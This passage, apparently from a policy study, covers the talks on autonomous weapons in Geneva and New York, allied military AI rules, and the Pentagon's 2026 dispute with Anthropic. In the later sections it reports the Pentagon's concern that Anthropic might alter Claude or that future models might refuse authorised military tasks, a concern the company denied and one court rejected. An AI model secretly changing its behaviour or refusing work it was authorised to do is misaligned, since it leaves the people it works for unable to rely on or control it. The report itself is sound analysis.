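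### Control, judgment and the order of the words

By the final week, much of the disagreement about the human role was over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". In the first phrase, "human" applies to both nouns, while the second, a compromise proposed by in den Bosch, requires only the judgment to be human. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record, contains the debate.

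Israel, Britain, Japan and Australia supported the new order. Israel's delegate said the old phrase encouraged people to think that someone must control a weapon continuously. The British delegate argued that controls exercised by people are only part of a wider set that also includes how a state governs its forces and designs its equipment. In the British view, humans must still judge what the law requires.

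Pakistan objected that control without the word "human" might suggest that "a machine could control itself". Finland's delegate accepted the new word order but gave this worry some support, pointing out that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can recall it, but that an autonomous one might still abort an attack through its own "self-control". Norway called the old wording "already a major concession", and Belgium described it as a compromise from meaningful human control. China also preferred the old order, arguing that human control was the core of the provision and included judgment.

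Ireland offered to accept the new order if the text also said that people must be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a person may have only seconds to react. Norway's delegate read the wording as requiring that somebody be able to act on a fresh judgment if the law demands one when circumstances change, but not as requiring constant control. Horowitz's air-to-air missile, which nobody can recall after launch, meets the American standard. On Norway's reading it would be lawful only if the law required no further judgment after launch, and on the reading that worried Singapore and Finland it might not be lawful at all.

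The United States wanted some of the practical measures to be stricter and others more flexible. Its delegate said it was not enough that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, because the law requires them to. The delegate said three measures were always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. But the delegate wanted to require that commanders be able to redirect or cancel an attack, or deactivate a weapon, only "to the extent feasible". The three necessary measures can all be taken before launch. This fits the directive, which lets a person exercise all the necessary judgment in advance.

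In den Bosch presented the finished report to the parties the following week, and the summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* kept the new word order, "control and human judgment". It also gave the aim as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had proposed that wording in place of a general reference to international law, and Britain, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland had supported it or been open to it. Others could easily accept it because the convention's preamble contains similar language. Human Rights Watch describes the change as narrowing the text to humanitarian law alone. Norway's delegate disagreed, and thought the American wording would still cover human rights law wherever that law applies in war.

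Other late changes are harder to defend as clarification. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not say which state objected to which passage. Austria told the parties that "a few delegations" had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

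In US domestic policy, by contrast, Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons from the design stage, and the Pentagon's Ethical Principles require AI to be reliable and traceable. In den Bosch had explained earlier in the week that some delegations did not regard such terms as agreed concepts of humanitarian law. A ministry can consistently require traceable software from its own engineers while refusing to owe it to other states, because it can revise the internal rule whenever it likes. But an internal rule has made little progress towards becoming an international norm if its author will not support it as an international standard.

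### Votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty have used the UN General Assembly to get around the consensus rule, because the Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. A second passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Klare (2024) reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the second resolution arranged informal consultations in New York in 2025.

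In November 2025, 156 states voted in committee for another resolution, and the United States joined Russia in opposing it. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

These majorities far exceed the third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink place most tipping points. They are evidence of wide support for international action, but not for any particular standard, because a government could vote for talks without deciding whether it wanted to ban weapons that target people. An Assembly vote also cannot oblige the CCW's parties to negotiate. The Assembly could start its own treaty process, but Russia insists that discussing the subject outside the CCW would be counterproductive, and the states with the most advanced weapons might not join a treaty made elsewhere.

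### The decision of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

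The parties instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The previous mandate had asked only for elements that an instrument might contain, "without prejudging its nature". The experts will now write the instrument itself, but its nature is still open. The parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

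The United States wanted voluntary norms rather than an immediate treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. In September, Russia had told the parties that human control is important but that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Ziegler (2026), a professor of international law at Lausanne, took a view closer to the critics' in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

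### Groundwork or delay

On one reading of this history, American policy gave the talks terms that governments can build on. The best evidence is the definition of an autonomous weapon. For years delegations had no agreed definition, and without one they could not regulate these weapons. The one they now share resembles the US directive's in structure and in at least one unusual detail. The United States also contributed practical measures that soldiers already understood. Britain and other allies defended similar ideas in their own words, which suggests that they had adopted the reasoning and were not just repeating the American text.

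Supporters of a treaty have a darker interpretation, which is that new rules look unnecessary if responsible governments already regulate these weapons internally and existing law covers the rest. The United States and Russia were still arguing in March 2026 that existing law was enough, bdnews24 (2026) reported. Every year of discussion also gives armies time to buy weapons they will later be reluctant to give up. Belgium's delegate complained that month of a "consensus spree" in which negotiators kept deleting paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Austria warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would not solve the remaining disputes.

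The directive made the American refusal of a binding treaty more respectable, because diplomats could point to a policy instead of asking for trust, but it probably did not cause the delay. Russia reached much the same position without relying on American policy, and Washington would have had reasons to avoid a treaty even if the Pentagon had never written a rule.

The agreed wording may also do less to create law than its drafters hoped. Before the experts adopted their report, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new obligations, that "control and human judgment" was not a new legal standard, and that its consent did not mean it accepted the contents as customary law. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. Any lawyer who later cites the report as evidence of *opinio juris* will have to address Turkey's statement.

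The groundwork reading is therefore convincing for the definition and much weaker for the human role, where governments have agreed on wording they interpret differently. The experts could make that wording more precise in their next draft, most obviously by adopting the ICRC's ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The United States would then have to block the text, stay out of it or give up an option that Directive 3000.09 leaves open. The elements agreed so far, as in den Bosch and Human Rights Watch describe them, do not seem to require the Pentagon to change its directive.

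## What allied governments adopted

While diplomats in Geneva argued over wording, several American allies wrote rules for their own forces. Britain and Australia have published theirs in some detail, and the members of NATO have agreed on a short list of principles. These texts closely resemble the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles in places, but none of them copies the Pentagon's senior review.

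| | United States | NATO | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2023 | October 2021, strategy revised July 2024 | Policy June 2022, directive November 2024 | March 2026 |
| Scope | Weapons with autonomous functions | All defence AI | Nearly all defence AI | All defence AI |
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Meaningful human control through context-appropriate human involvement | Human judgement and accountability, with a degree of control that depends on the technology |
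| Who must approve | Three senior officials, twice, for certain autonomous weapons | Left to members | An official or committee whose rank depends on the ethical risk | No separate approval, but an Accountable Officer must accept the risks |
| Legal review | Before development and before fielding | Left to members, though use must be lawful | Required by Article 36 | Required by Article 36 |
| Exceptions | The Deputy Secretary can waive senior review for urgent military need | None | "Tailoring" where a project cannot comply | None |

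### NATO's wording

NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in the development and use of AI, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site. The Pentagon had used the same phrase in the first of its Ethical Principles, twenty months before NATO adopted its own. NATO's list also includes "governability", an unusual word that matches the Pentagon's "governable" and likewise covers switching off systems that misbehave. These similarities make it unlikely that the two lists were written independently.

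NATO decides by consensus, so the United States also had to agree to the text. This makes the link to American policy fairly secure, but the text is weaker evidence that the American example persuaded other governments, because the United States took part in the decision.

NATO's phrase is about taking care with any AI system, including one that schedules lorry repairs, and does not deal specifically with decisions to use force. It is easily mistaken for the standard of human judgment in Directive 3000.09, but an official who cites it as allied support for the directive is claiming too much. The principles also do not specify any approvers, and NATO could not order a member's defence ministry to appoint them.

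### The British policy of 2022

Britain took longer to turn its principles into a procedure, but it went further than NATO. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set out five principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry had consulted more than 100 experts over more than eighteen months, so it began work before NATO published its principles but probably after the Pentagon adopted its own.

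The one documented personal link to the Pentagon is Merel Ekelhof, who sat on the UK Ministry of Defence's fifteen-member ethics panel in a personal capacity while she was an exchange officer at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. But the panel also included Richard Moyes, a co-founder of the campaign group Article 36. The panel helped to shape the principles but, according to the ministry, had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons. American thinking on AI ethics could therefore have reached London through Ekelhof, but her membership is not evidence of whether Directive 3000.09 did.

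British specialists knew the directive. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a House of Lords committee that Britain could not adopt it wholesale because the two defence ministries differ too much in organisation and procedure. Watts also found its standard of human judgment ambiguous and "possibly elastic".

### Who signs for a British AI project

The UK Ministry of Defence set out the procedure in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), usually called JSP 936. Its first part is a directive in the same sense as the American one. It covers software that recognises targets, plans operations or helps with personnel decisions, but not public search engines or low-risk office tools.

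A project team must assess the ethical risks at the outset, and again whenever the project changes enough to alter them. The team considers how bad each harm would be and how likely it is, after allowing for the controls meant to prevent it. The overall rating determines who must approve the project:

- **Minor or moderate risk:** the part of the ministry running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision.
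- **Major risk:** a body that oversees the whole ministry, such as its investment approvals committee.
- **Severe or critical risk:** the second permanent secretary, a very senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases ministers.

A project whose budget is too small to bring it to a minister can still reach one if its ethical risks are high enough.

Suppose the British Army wants the small drone described earlier, which searches an area for one model of enemy tank. The team might identify a risk that the drone mistakes a farm vehicle for a tank, and propose using it only in areas that civilians have left. If the remaining risk is severe, the second permanent secretary must decide whether to approve the drone, but if the controls reduce the risk to moderate, the Army can approve it. In the United States, the same drone would go to three senior officials however good its controls were.

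JSP 936 singles out AI "in kinetic effects", meaning AI involved in physical attacks, for special attention. But it requires teams to refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". The most natural reading is that a weapon with a low enough ethical risk rating needs no senior sign-off.

The British system can cover a program like Lavender, which might fall outside Directive 3000.09. It also applies the ethical principles to early research, whereas the American senior review starts only at formal development. But a British team that wants to avoid senior scrutiny has an incentive to overrate its controls. American teams have a similar incentive to call a weapon semi-autonomous, but a reviewer can check that label against a definition, which is firmer than an estimate of remaining risk.

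### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

JSP 936 also requires each main organisation in the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the job as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers make sure that their organisation has staff, training and a way to escalate serious risks. They do not approve AI projects, test systems or certify them, and project leaders manage most risks locally.

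Their most formal duty arises when AI moves between organisations, for example from a research laboratory to the Navy. The receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's board must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors could check.

By October 2025, seventeen organisations had appointed officers to oversee AI, including the three armed services and Sheffield Forgemasters, a state-owned steelworks, though some had no AI yet. More than half had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics. The UK Ministry of Defence called its implementation "formative" and described mostly administrative changes, such as new internal policies and coordination groups. Britain has adopted a procedure with identifiable approvers, which is more than most governments have published,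 but this does not yet show that the procedure has changed any weapon.

### Exceptions and revisions

Britain's JSP 936 has a looser counterpart to the American waiver. Projects that cannot meet all of its requirements may "tailor" them, provided that they assess and manage the extra risk. The section on tailoring does not require an emergency or a particular official's approval, both of which the American waiver requires.

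The ministry presented this flexibility as temporary. Its cover note calls JSP 936 an "ideal end state" and tells organisations that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the panel also discussed how the process for buying urgently needed equipment might have to change for AI.

JSP 936 may change soon, because the ministry promised to review it at least every two years. In June 2026 the defence secretary, John Healey, and the heads of the armed forces and the ministry's civil service signed a letter promising a new strategic approach to AI. The letter, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), says much more about adopting AI quickly than about restraining it, although it also promises to develop the ministry's "legal and ethical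 framework". Healey resigned that summer. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reported that by September the ministry had its third defence secretary of the year.

### What "fully autonomous" rules out

Britain departs most visibly from the American model by rejecting a category of weapon. Its 2022 policy says the country "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". Directive 3000.09 does not rule out any type of autonomous weapon.

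Britain's definition makes the difference smaller. It considers a weapon unacceptable if it identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or setting the system's operating limits in advance. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, whose defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. A tank-hunting drone might also meet the standard if its commander had fixed its search area, target type and flight time. Britain would then not consider the drone "fully autonomous", although it would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

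A witness before a committee of the UK Parliament noticed "a palpable, discernible awkwardness" in the ministry about the ordinary term "autonomous weapons systems", and called Britain something of an international outlier on the definition. The same witness thought other countries might adopt the idea of context-appropriate involvement. In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed the admission that some weapons would cross a line, but complained that the policy lacked detail. The UK Government has since told the UN that "fully autonomous" also covers weapons that operate outside human responsibility and accountability, a definition that any government could say excludes its own weapons.

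In JSP 936, the ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does its work rather than on what the work is. It accepts that some concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but considers it much more likely that a team could find a way. This is close to the American view that no type of weapon is forbidden in advance, although the British text uses the language of "meaningful human control".

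Britain has been less attached to that language abroad, and in Geneva it supported "control and human judgment" instead. Like the United States with traceability, Britain seems more willing to hold its own staff to demanding wording than to accept that wording as an obligation to other governments.

France has taken a similar position. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond human control. Two years later the ministry's ethics committee advised it to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but allow "partially autonomous" ones that choose and attack targets within limits set by a commander. As in Britain, human control depends mainly on those limits.

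Japan too has told the UN that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2025 its defence ministry issued guidelines that sort AI projects by risk and require legal, policy and technical reviews of the riskier ones. Canada promised "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force in its 2017 defence policy, a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American standard.

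The British and French promises to refuse fully autonomous weapons still have some value. A minister who has publicly made such a promise will face questions about any system that looks fully autonomous, while an American official can answer the same questions by pointing to an approval process. But the promises would probably allow many weapons that the Pentagon sends to senior review.

### Australia's link through the Declaration

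Australia offers the best documentary evidence that American policy reached an ally's internal rules. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) says it implements the country's commitments under the 2023 Political Declaration and the summit texts from The Hague and Seoul. The Declaration drew on the Pentagon's rules, so it links American policy to Australia's.

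The Australian policy adopted little of the directive. It does not cite the directive, separate autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons, or set up a senior review. Instead, it requires every AI system to have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who is responsible for the system at its current stage. When a system moves from purchase into service, for instance, the outgoing officer must explain its risks and limitations before handing it over, and both the risks and the transfer must be recorded. The officer also chooses how people will control the system. The policy's examples range from a human in the loop to "Machine-Machine-Teaming".

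The Accountable Officer in the Australian policy gives a court or an inquiry someone to question after a mistake. The role does less to prevent mistakes than the senior review does, because the official who accepts the risk may be the one who wants the weapon. The Declaration called for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, but the Australian policy does not specify how senior an Accountable Officer must be.

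The Australian principles also have more than one possible source. All five match British ones, and one has an identical title, "Bias and harm mitigation". Some of the wording sounds more American. For example, Australian staff must "exercise informed judgement and care", and AI must perform reliably in "well-defined use cases", where the Pentagon asks for "well-defined uses". The Australian Department of Defence credits two civilian documents, the government's AI policy of 2024 and its ethics framework of 2019, which is older than the Pentagon's principles. Australia may therefore have borrowed from Britain and the United States, or all three may have adapted ideas already common in civilian AI ethics.

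### Rules that arrive inside a system

An ally can end up working to an American standard without adopting it. An Australian author writing on The Cove describes an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by a coalition partner's AI. The officer did not build the model, has never met the analysts behind the recommendation, and has to ask a legal adviser over the radio, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The author says that in practice, Australians in coalitions follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

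This is one professional's account, not official doctrine, but the mechanism is plausible. A targeting system determines how much evidence an operator sees, how a confidence score appears and how long the operator has to approve a strike. Those choices can shape the operator's judgment more than a sentence in a policy does. An Australian commander is still bound by Australian law, so the article proposes that legal advisers ask whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, regardless of the standard the partner's tool reflects.

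JSP 936 tries to deal with the same problem. Before British forces use foreign AI, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy and must have a statement of ethical assurance. In principle, this subjects American software to a British check, but the check will be weak if the supplier keeps the training data and test results secret. The June 2026 letter may offer a partial answer, since the ministry wants to explore with Britain's AI Security Institute how to quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier". The ministry also promises to work with Washington on British access to American frontier models.

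Britain would find it hard to refuse a system that failed the check. It announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States in September 2026, partly to help their forces work together. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, expect British reliance on American technology to continue and report that some policymakers fear an American "kill switch". That dependence gives the United States influence that has little to do with the quality of American rules. This influence is mildly coercive, and a British government could resist it more easily with another supplier.

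Britain learns from Ukraine as well as from Washington. A month earlier it became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. The June letter had already drawn the lesson from Ukraine that Britain must adopt AI faster. Experience from the front may thus lead the ministry to shorten its procedures, even while cooperation with NATO encourages it to adopt shared ones.

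### Exchanges and arms sales

Allied officials also meet regularly through the AI Partnership for Defense, which the Pentagon's Joint AI Center started in September 2020 with twelve other countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Officials can compare policies there before publishing them. Internal rules may well spread through such contact, but membership alone does not show that any ministry copied one.

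Joint drafting is better evidence of what allies accepted. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea sponsored draft articles with the United States in the UN talks, and a government that sponsors a text has accepted its reasoning, at least for negotiating purposes. But a Japanese or South Korean minister could not have learned from those articles which officials should approve a weapon.

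The directive deals with exports in two short passages. The Department of Defense handles sales and transfers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under its existing procedures for protecting technology and disclosing sensitive information to foreigners. These procedures apply even to semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt from the domestic senior review. The Under Secretary for Policy approves the department's position on each sale.

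The directive gives the Pentagon an opportunity to influence foreign buyers but sets no new conditions for them, such as adopting American standards of human judgment or creating their own senior review. American officials could ask for such assurances in a particular deal, but those terms would rarely be public.

A buyer inherits the weapon's design, normally including the operator controls that the directive requires, but might not inherit American restrictions on its use. If a company exported a drone that could attack by itself, and the American military used it only against targets chosen by an operator, the buyer would receive the autonomous mode without the American practice of leaving it off.

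### China, India and Israel

Similar principles appear outside the US alliance system, so an ally's resemblance to American policy does not by itself show American influence. In October 2024 India's armed forces introduced a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, built on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. India has no defence treaty with the United States and has not endorsed the Political Declaration. Principles this general probably have a common source in civilian AI ethics, as Australia says its own do. India is an imperfect comparison, however, because it cooperates with the United States on defence technology.

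China, like Britain and France, adopted a narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it condemns, although it had no alliance to please. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in effect and able to evolve by learning. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. Narrow definitions let these governments condemn "fully autonomous" weapons while keeping most of the autonomous weapons they might actually use, which is a sufficient motive for all three.

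Israel is harder to classify because it is a close American partner without a mutual defence treaty. American influence could explain why it opposes a requirement of continuous human control, but so could its need to defend against rocket attacks. Israel, the United States, Britain and Singapore all have air defences that may need to react faster than a person can, so all four have reason to reject a rule that would forbid this.

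The dispute over Lavender also shows that shared wording establishes little. The Israeli military says the system is "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", a sentence that would fit into British or Australian policy. +972 Magazine, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that staff sometimes approved the system's recommendations after about twenty seconds, an account the military rejects. As the article on The Cove argues, even if the military's account is accurate, an outsider could not verify how people exercised their authority, because the procedure is not public. The same problem would arise with an ally that copied every word of Directive 3000.09 but published nothing about its decisions.

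## How defence rules reach companies through contracts

Directive 3000.09 binds only officials, but they decide what the Pentagon buys and on what terms, so the directive reaches weapon makers through the contracts they sign. A supplier can also use a contract to bar its customer from certain uses of a product. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought over two such restrictions, one of which was stricter than the directive.

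### From checklist to specification

The programme manager who runs a weapon's purchase has to satisfy the senior reviewers. Much of the evidence can come only from the company that builds the weapon, so the manager has to turn the directive's checklist into contract terms. The requirement for an interface that trained operators understand becomes a design specification. The requirement for realistic testing becomes a test plan and a list of data that the company must hand over. The requirement that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon becomes a right to software support.

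If the company then delivers a drone with a confusing interface, it has broken its contract, and the Pentagon can reject the drone or withhold payment. But if the manager left the interface out of the specification, the company has no contractual duty to fix it, however clear the directive is.

Whether a drone needs senior review can depend on the specification. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", who supervises the drone and can intervene. If the Army bought the Altius to hunt for targets under that kind of supervision, the drone would need senior review, but it would be exempt if an operator had to select every target.

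Suppose the Army wants to buy the Altius as an exempt weapon. Weapons contracts are seldom public in full, but the directive implies roughly what this one would need:

- software that prevents an attack until the operator has selected a target, even if the radio link fails
- a display that shows which automatic functions are on, and controls to switch them off
- Anduril's own test data, and access for government testers who will try jamming and decoys
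- a duty to warn the programme office before any update that changes how the drone finds or attacks targets

The specification could allow some automation. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an attack drone made by AeroVironment, could keep pursuing a target after losing contact with the operator who had selected it. The directive allows this in a semi-autonomous weapon. The duty to warn about updates matters because a software change alone could turn an exempt drone into one that needs senior review.

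### Responsible-AI guidance and its uncertain status

Most of the AI the Pentagon buys is not in weapons. For AI in general, the department wrote guidance to help suppliers apply its five Ethical Principles. In November 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, published guidelines with questions for company and government staff to answer when planning, developing and deploying a system. At the planning stage, for instance, they had to define the system's task, choose a baseline for measuring its performance, identify who was responsible for it, consider whom it could harm and agree how to withdraw it if it failed. A department-wide Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in 2022, and an online toolkit in 2023.

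This guidance bound a company only where a contract repeated it, and its status is now uncertain. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War (2026)) that told the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. The memorandum does not cancel the Ethical Principles or mention them. Its section on "Responsible AI", subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", tells officials to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. It does not cover reliability, audits or switching off a system that misbehaves, which were central to the older guidance.

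Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Read literally, this power could extend to the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, although the memorandum does not mention the directive. The Pentagon's budget request would also have cut funding for the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Programme managers could still write the old requirements into contracts, but they were now under pressure to ask for less evidence and accept it sooner.

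### How three AI companies changed their rules

The makers of general-purpose AI models have gradually loosened their own rules on military use. Google adopted its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to pursue weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. On 4 February 2025 Google removed that promise, along with one about surveillance, and committed more generally to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that used Google's Gemini, as Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*.

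OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. By the end of February 2026, it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems for "all lawful purposes", with some exceptions.

Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it would relax its usage policy for selected government agencies, for example to allow analysis of foreign intelligence. By January 2026 the version for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations. That version had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts neither side contested in the later dispute. The Pentagon did not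 at first treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

All three companies moved towards allowing more military work, as one would expect if they were competing for contracts. They may also have had other reasons, since OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that the people defending democracies need good AI. Anthropic's remaining limit on weapons was still stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review.

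### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could be on GenAI.mil only if the company dropped all its restrictions and allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In his January memorandum, Hegseth then ordered the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Like the directive, the memorandum gave an order to an official, but its purpose was to change what companies agreed to.

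The word "lawful" protects a supplier less than it may seem to. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the Pentagon could waive senior review for an autonomous weapon without breaking any law, as long as the weapon complied with the law of war. A company that had accepted the standard language without additions would then have no contractual ground to object to the use of its model in that weapon.

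Between December 2025 and March 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Amodei argued that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not a challenge to the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

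Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and exclude it from government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

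Amodei refused on 26 February. His argument about weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) was mainly technical. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, but that current frontier AI was not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

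Amodei's argument about surveillance was mainly legal and political. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He considered this incompatible with democratic values and thought the law had not caught up. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security.

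### The designation

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

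Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning to say the two sides were "very close here" on contract language.

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, accused the company of hostility in the press, and claimed that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said the last claim referred to a meeting in December, where Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted any such role. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the limits concerned broad areas of use and that operational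 decisions belonged to the military.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing and had gone beyond the statute at issue, which is meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model it had delivered, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before use. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

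The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

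The two judges may have been worried about Claude at different stages, before and after delivery. Anthropic cannot change a model it has already delivered, but it trains the next one, and tests might not reveal a tendency to refuse certain tasks. The same is true of every other AI company, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concern therefore depends on whether the Pentagon has a particular reason to distrust Anthropic. Katsas deferred to the department's judgment, while Lin found that the distrust came mainly from the company's criticism.

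For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth also announced a wider ban on all business with Anthropic, but government lawyers conceded that defence contractors could use Claude for other work and even, under a general licence, to write software for a military system (Wiley, a law firm, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). Lin then held that the wider ban had no basis in the statute.

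Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases.

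### What OpenAI's agreement takes from the directive

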